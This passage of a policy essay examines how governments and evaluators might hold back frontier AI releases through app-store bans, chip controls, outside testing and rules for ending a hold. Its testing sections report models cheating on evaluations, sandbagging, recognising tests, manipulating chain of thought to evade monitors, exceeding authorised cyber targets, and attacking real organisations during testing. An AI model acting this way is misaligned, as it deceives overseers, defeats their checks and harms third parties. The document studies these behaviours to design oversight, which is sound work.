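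The US ban on TikTok is a useful comparison. Congress passed a law in 2024 that threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines of up to $5,000 per user if they kept distributing or hosting the Chinese-owned app. Apple and Google removed it in January 2025, just before the ban took effect. TikTok switched itself off for less than a day and came back after Trump promised not to penalise its suppliers. The stores waited nearly four more weeks to restore the app, until they received written assurances from the Justice Department. In the meantime, Americans who already had the app could use it, but new users couldn't get it from the stores.

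A law aimed at distributors can work without the developer's cooperation if the possible fine is large enough to deter companies that earn little from any one app, but only as long as those companies expect the government to enforce it. For an AI model, a ban that included hosting companies would restrict access far more than one limited to app stores, because it could also cut off the website and the API.

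### Chips and rented computing

Chip suppliers are further from the user. They see who buys their hardware, and data centre operators see who rents it. Usually neither can identify a particular model, let alone stop its release. But a developer that can't get enough computing power can't train its next model on time, which gives governments some indirect influence over foreign developers.

US export rules had long kept the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. As the rules tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route.

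Under the rule, companies need a licence to supply advanced US chips to a foreign data centre if they know the data centre gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The licence requirement also applies when someone uses the computing power to train or supply models for those companies (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)). Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the operator starts using them in this way (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Some operators that already provide such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according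 to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The rule makes suppliers and data centres act as record-keepers and verifiers, much as Heim and colleagues proposed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the department presumes the exporter knows of a violation. The department can also send is-informed letters, as it did to Anthropic.

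The legal basis is again uncertain. As WilmerHale points out, the rule departs from the department's earlier advice on cloud computing, and Congress has not passed the bill on remote access. But the department's case seems stronger than it was against Anthropic, because the chips themselves left the United States. The rule treats a change in how a data centre uses them as a new transfer that needs permission.

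The limit can delay a restricted company's next model much more easily than it can hold back one that already exists. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years of training to reach the 10^26 operations at which the FRONTIER Act starts to apply. The same 750 could run 11 copies of Kimi K3, if the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for it were H100s.

### What the rule could do to release dates

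Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents most of its training computers and prefers providers abroad. A Reuters report in The Business Times cites an unnamed person as saying that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing. Kimi K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and is looking for computing in Europe and considering Chinese chips.

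Other companies may be less affected. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. He called 2027 critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can support long training runs. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has also been delayed, possibly into 2027, but a source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

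These are early forecasts from unnamed people, and Moonshot's worst case assumes that it loses all its overseas computing. If they are right, the rule would delay substitutes for a held US model. The average wait for Moonshot's next major release would rise from three months to six, if the releases were evenly spaced. Suppose that, in Commey's model, Chinese open weights account for half of the adversaries' baseline rate of 0.95 a year, and that the rule halves their contribution. The share of adversaries still without a substitute after six months would rise from 62% to 70%. The share after 30 days would rise only from 92% to 94%, so the rule matters mainly for long holds.

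Chip controls are a crude way to influence releases because they slow harmless and dangerous models alike and don't end when a model passes a safety test. The department reviews licence applications case by case, so it could in principle offer computing power to a foreign developer that agreed to outside testing before publishing any weights. But a developer with enough domestic chips would have little reason to accept.

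The controls may also push developers towards open weights. Mint argues that limited access to chips helps explain why Chinese companies publish their models, since other companies can then run them on hardware the developer can't get. If so, the United States would be delaying future models while encouraging the form of release it can't reverse.

### Copying and internal use

Distillation lets a developer gain some of another model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. The defence for a hosted model is to find and close suspicious accounts, which both its developer and the platforms selling it can do.

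A hold makes distillation easier to block, because a few dozen approved partners are easier to watch than the general public. But a determined developer can switch to another company's model. As American defences improved, Moonshot turned from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Google's and Meta's, according to one of The Business Times' sources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly delays updates to existing models, while limits on computing have more effect on the large training runs behind new flagships. The two measures therefore slow different kinds of release, and neither does much to delay the release of a model that is already finished.

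Most of these companies cannot restrict a developer's internal deployment of a model. App stores and model hosts are not involved in it. A cloud platform may supply the machines, but its billing records would look similar whether the developer's staff were testing safeguards or using the model to build its successor. Hardware that locks the weights would keep them in authorised environments, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* accepts that it would not prevent misuse inside them. To restrict internal use, an outsider would need to see what the developer's staff ask the model to do and be able to block some of it.

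## Testing a held model and deciding when the hold ends

Whoever can keep a model off the market also needs a rule for ending the hold. When the US government took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, members of Congress had to ask the Commerce Department what would get the order lifted. Without a rule, an official who dislikes a developer can leave the hold in place, and a developer can keep arguing that it has done enough.

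### Four ways to end a hold

The simplest rule is to end the hold on a fixed date. Officials can't stall the release, and defenders know how long they have to prepare. But the developer can use up the testing time by answering testers slowly, and the model goes on sale even if the evidence is still unclear on the last day.

If the hold lasts until the model passes a test, unclear evidence keeps the model off the market. The tester can stall by asking for more time, and whoever sets the pass mark can stall by raising it. A developer that holds back its own model both runs the test and sets the pass mark, as Anthropic has done since it paused general releases in November.

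Companies' written policies don't settle much either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked twelve of them against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision.

A hold can also end when defenders reach a milestone, such as patching 80% of the serious flaws that a model has found. This ties the delay to its purpose, but people who never agreed to the hold can delay its end. At the patching rate estimated earlier for open-source maintainers in Project Glasswing, about 1.1 a year, reaching 80% would take nearly 18 months. The model would keep finding new flaws, so the target has to be a fixed list. Someone other than the developer should write that list, because a developer in a hurry could report fewer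 flaws. Commey suggests that a release review should estimate how fast the selected defenders deploy protection and how much they cover. If nobody can measure those things, the hold also needs an end date.

Finally, officials or early users can decide when the hold ends. An official can stall by not answering, and has a reason to, since people are more likely to blame officials for releasing a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one. According to Johnson, Amodei has suggested that Congress could let CAISSI (called CAISI until the autumn) decide when a pause is warranted. If its standard were as secret as the current review framework, a developer couldn't tell whether officials were still examining the evidence or just waiting.

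A forum post titled *Proposal* describes a "Glasswing Standard", under which the large laboratories and the government would agree on a standing group with early access to new models. At first, each member would only publish regular reports on whether it thought a model was safe yet. Members would have no power over the release and no liability for being wrong, but their reports would show over time whose judgement was good. Later, governments might require a super-majority of the group to approve a release, or wait until few bug reports were coming in. The post suggests two or three months of exclusive access.

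A commenter objected that this would favour organisations that are already powerful, and that a few months is a significant part of the time before the next model arrives. The proposer replied that membership could rotate and that laboratories could check how members used the model. But members would still have their own interests. A bank that has a frontier model while its rivals don't may be slow to call it safe, and a firm that wants an invitation to the next preview may call it safe too soon. A vote would also let members block a release by doing nothing. If a release needed approval from two-thirds of 50 members, 17 that never replied could block it. The advisory reports seem better than the vote, since nobody can stall a release by failing to write one.

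### What a tester needs

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on the day OpenAI's June preview began, shows most of what an outside tester needs. METR (2026) received the final model and a version without its usual safeguards. It could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI updated its answers to a risk questionnaire and told METR about incidents during internal use.

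A tester needs access to the model both with and without its safeguards. Testing it without them shows what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could get out of it, and testing it with them shows how much of that the safeguards prevent. Government testers have similar access. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and that developers frequently gave it models with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI's newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

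Testers need computing power and good software around the model, or they may miss what it can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzles that measures how efficiently an AI system learns something new. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with specialised software and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. A tester with only the standard setup could approve a model that a determined attacker could use to cause harm.

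The time available to outside evaluators varies widely. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, got an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second on 26 January, according to the system card (a developer's safety report on a model) quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. METR spent about 11 weeks on a study of Anthropic's research later in the year.

A tester also has to be free to report what it finds. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR warned against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

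Testing creates its own risks, especially when the version tested has no safeguards. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. A tester therefore needs isolated systems and tight security before receiving a held model.

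### Working inside the developer

A test just before release can't show whether a model has learned to hide bad behaviour from its developer's monitoring. METR says that checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. In 2026 Anthropic began giving this access to a few outsiders, called "embedded evaluators".

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted information.

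Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, began in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and their safeguards. By the end of November, Johnson was describing METR, SecureBio and Faculty as all having "employee-like access", so either SecureBio's role had grown or the phrase covers quite different arrangements.

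The reported terms let evaluators look and publish, but give them no say over when Anthropic releases a model. There are also few evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and that METR's staff could spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Six people might be enough for one hold on one model if they could drop everything else.

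Redactions could be a bigger obstacle. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed came from the 11-week study, which was separate from the embedded work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful to its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That is a fair reason to keep them from the public, but whoever decides on a hold would need to see them.

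Government testers can more easily keep their questions secret from developers. CAISSI and the company Scale AI built a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have harmless or harmful uses, and withheld the questions. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

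### How far to trust a result

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested this way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. If METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. If it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. If it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours. If a rule ended the hold on any model with a time horizon below 24 hours, this model's release would have depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR trusted none of the figures and relied partly on other results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

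The choice of test can even reverse a comparison. OpenAI and AISI both tested whether models stay within the limits of a cybersecurity task. OpenAI set difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often a model went beyond its authorised target, according to *GPT-6 Astra*. AISI used simulated systems and counted full supply-chain attacks, in which the model reached its target by planting malicious code in third-party software. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives AISI's results.

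| Model | Exceeded its target in OpenAI's test | Completed an out-of-scope attack in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The newer model looks much safer on the first test but much more dangerous on the second, so a developer that could choose the test after seeing both results could easily end a hold. AISI's figure for Astra also depended on the wording of the instructions, falling substantially when they stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

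A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave unusually well, or do badly on purpose to hide an ability (sandbagging). Either could end a hold too early. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time in one set of tests. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, the model mentioned tests less and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models (Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*). By January 2026, Apollo saw so much test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo didn't consider its own results much evidence about the model's alignment.

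Counting such remarks doesn't solve the problem. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 (Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*), but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Models have also become better at controlling their chain of thought. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter it 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected in experiments that pushed it to evade monitors. These experiments don't show that it does so unprompted.

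The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitors. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz, reports that outside evaluators also disagreed about the model. In biology, Sequitur Research found large improvements over the earlier model, while SecureBio found some gains and some losses. In cybersecurity, AISI placed the model at the frontier, while the company Irregular found no improvement. Mowshowitz thinks the most likely explanation for the biology results is that the model recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed, though differences between the tests could also explain them. During a hold, it is safer not to treat a low score from one evaluator as proof that the model lacks an ability.

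Short tests are especially likely to miss rare failures. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts. A team that makes 300 attempts has a 26% chance of seeing it fail, and a team that makes 3,000 has a 95% chance. After general release, users could make a million attempts and get past the safeguard about 1,000 times.

Safeguards also change after the test. OpenAI says it strengthened GPT-5.6's defences with its partners during the preview, so METR's report can't have covered the final system. With GPT-6.2, the company adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak. A hold should encourage such repairs, but they mean that the earlier test result no longer applies to the system people will use. A pass should therefore apply only to a named version. The developer would need a short retest if it changed the safeguards and a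 full retest if it changed the weights.

### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture doesn't fit these criteria well, because Anthropic will pay it directly for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Accenture is a large company with many clients, so one contract may not make it dependent on Anthropic, but it still has a financial interest in keeping Anthropic's business.

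Suppose an evaluator hopes to get $50 million of future work from a developer, and a damaging report would cut the chance of that by 40 percentage points. The report would cost the evaluator $20 million in expected income. In the earlier example, the developer gains that much from each day of an early launch, so a developer can easily afford to make leniency worthwhile for the evaluator.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, though it accepts model access and computing credits from them (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so donations can support a serious organisation. But developers still choose whom to invite and could cut off access. For a contested hold, it would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for a regulator to assign the evaluator.

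The 72-hour reporting duty in the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft would help an honest evaluator, who could tell the client that the law left no choice. A reluctant evaluator could avoid the duty by calling a result preliminary, because the 72 hours start only once the evaluator has found an imminent catastrophic risk. The duty would be harder to avoid if the 72 hours started at the first result above a specified threshold. The law should also make the duty override confidentiality agreements and require evaluators to report when they couldn't reach a conclusion. In existing federal guidance, telling the government about testing incidents is only one of ten voluntary practices (Executive Gov).

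### A complete rule for a 30-day hold

Suppose early tests show that a hosted model can build working attacks on well-protected software, and an official has the legal power to hold it. One possible rule would work like this:

1. **Start.** The developer hands over a fixed list of items: both versions of the model, its chain of thought, computing power, and all relevant internal test results, with a signed statement that nothing is missing. The evaluator has two working days to name any gap. If it names none, the 30 days begin.
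2. **Test.** The evaluator tries to get the safeguarded model to complete 100 attack tasks that the developer has never seen. The model passes if it completes no more than two. The version without safeguards must also do about as well as in the early tests, or the result counts as unclear, because the model may be sandbagging.
3. **Report.** The evaluator reports to the developer and the official by day 20. A pass ends the hold at once. A missing report counts as an unclear result.
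4. **Extension.** After a failed or unclear result, the official can add 30 days, once, by publishing reasons before day 30. They must say what evidence would settle the matter.
5. **Appeal.** The developer can appeal against the hold or the extension to a judge, who sees the unredacted evidence and rules within ten days.
6. **Expiry.** The hold ends on day 30 without published reasons, and on day 60 with them. To continue it, officials would need a separate court order.

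The pass mark allows for a few failures by chance. If the attempts are independent, a model whose safeguards fail on 1% of such tasks would pass about 92% of the time, and one with a 5% failure rate about 12% of the time. A stricter mark would catch more bad models but also hold more good ones.

A developer that withholds a listed item delays the start of its own 30 days, at a cost of $20 million a day. It has more reason to hide a bad internal result, which saves it $600 million if the result would have justified the extension. With a 50% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be at least $1.2 billion to deter this. Under the rule, the evaluator runs the deciding test itself, which limits what the developer gains by hiding results. Evaluators who can interview staff are also more likely to discover them. If the result comes to light after release, officials can hold a hosted model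 again. For open weights, the deciding test would have to use the version without safeguards.

A pass ends the hold automatically, so an official can't keep a safe model off the market by never deciding. If the result is unclear and the official fails to decide, this delays the release by at most ten days, from the report on day 20 to the hold's expiry on day 30. But if there is no decision after a failed test, the hold would expire on a model that everyone has reason to think is dangerous. This could happen by accident if the agency is understaffed, or on purpose if the government thinks the dangers are exaggerated.

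To fix this, the evaluator's published report of a failed test could count as the reasons for an extension, unless the official publishes reasons for ending the hold. The developer would then have until day 60 to repair the safeguards and pass a retest. If the model still failed and no official went to court, it could go on sale on day 61.
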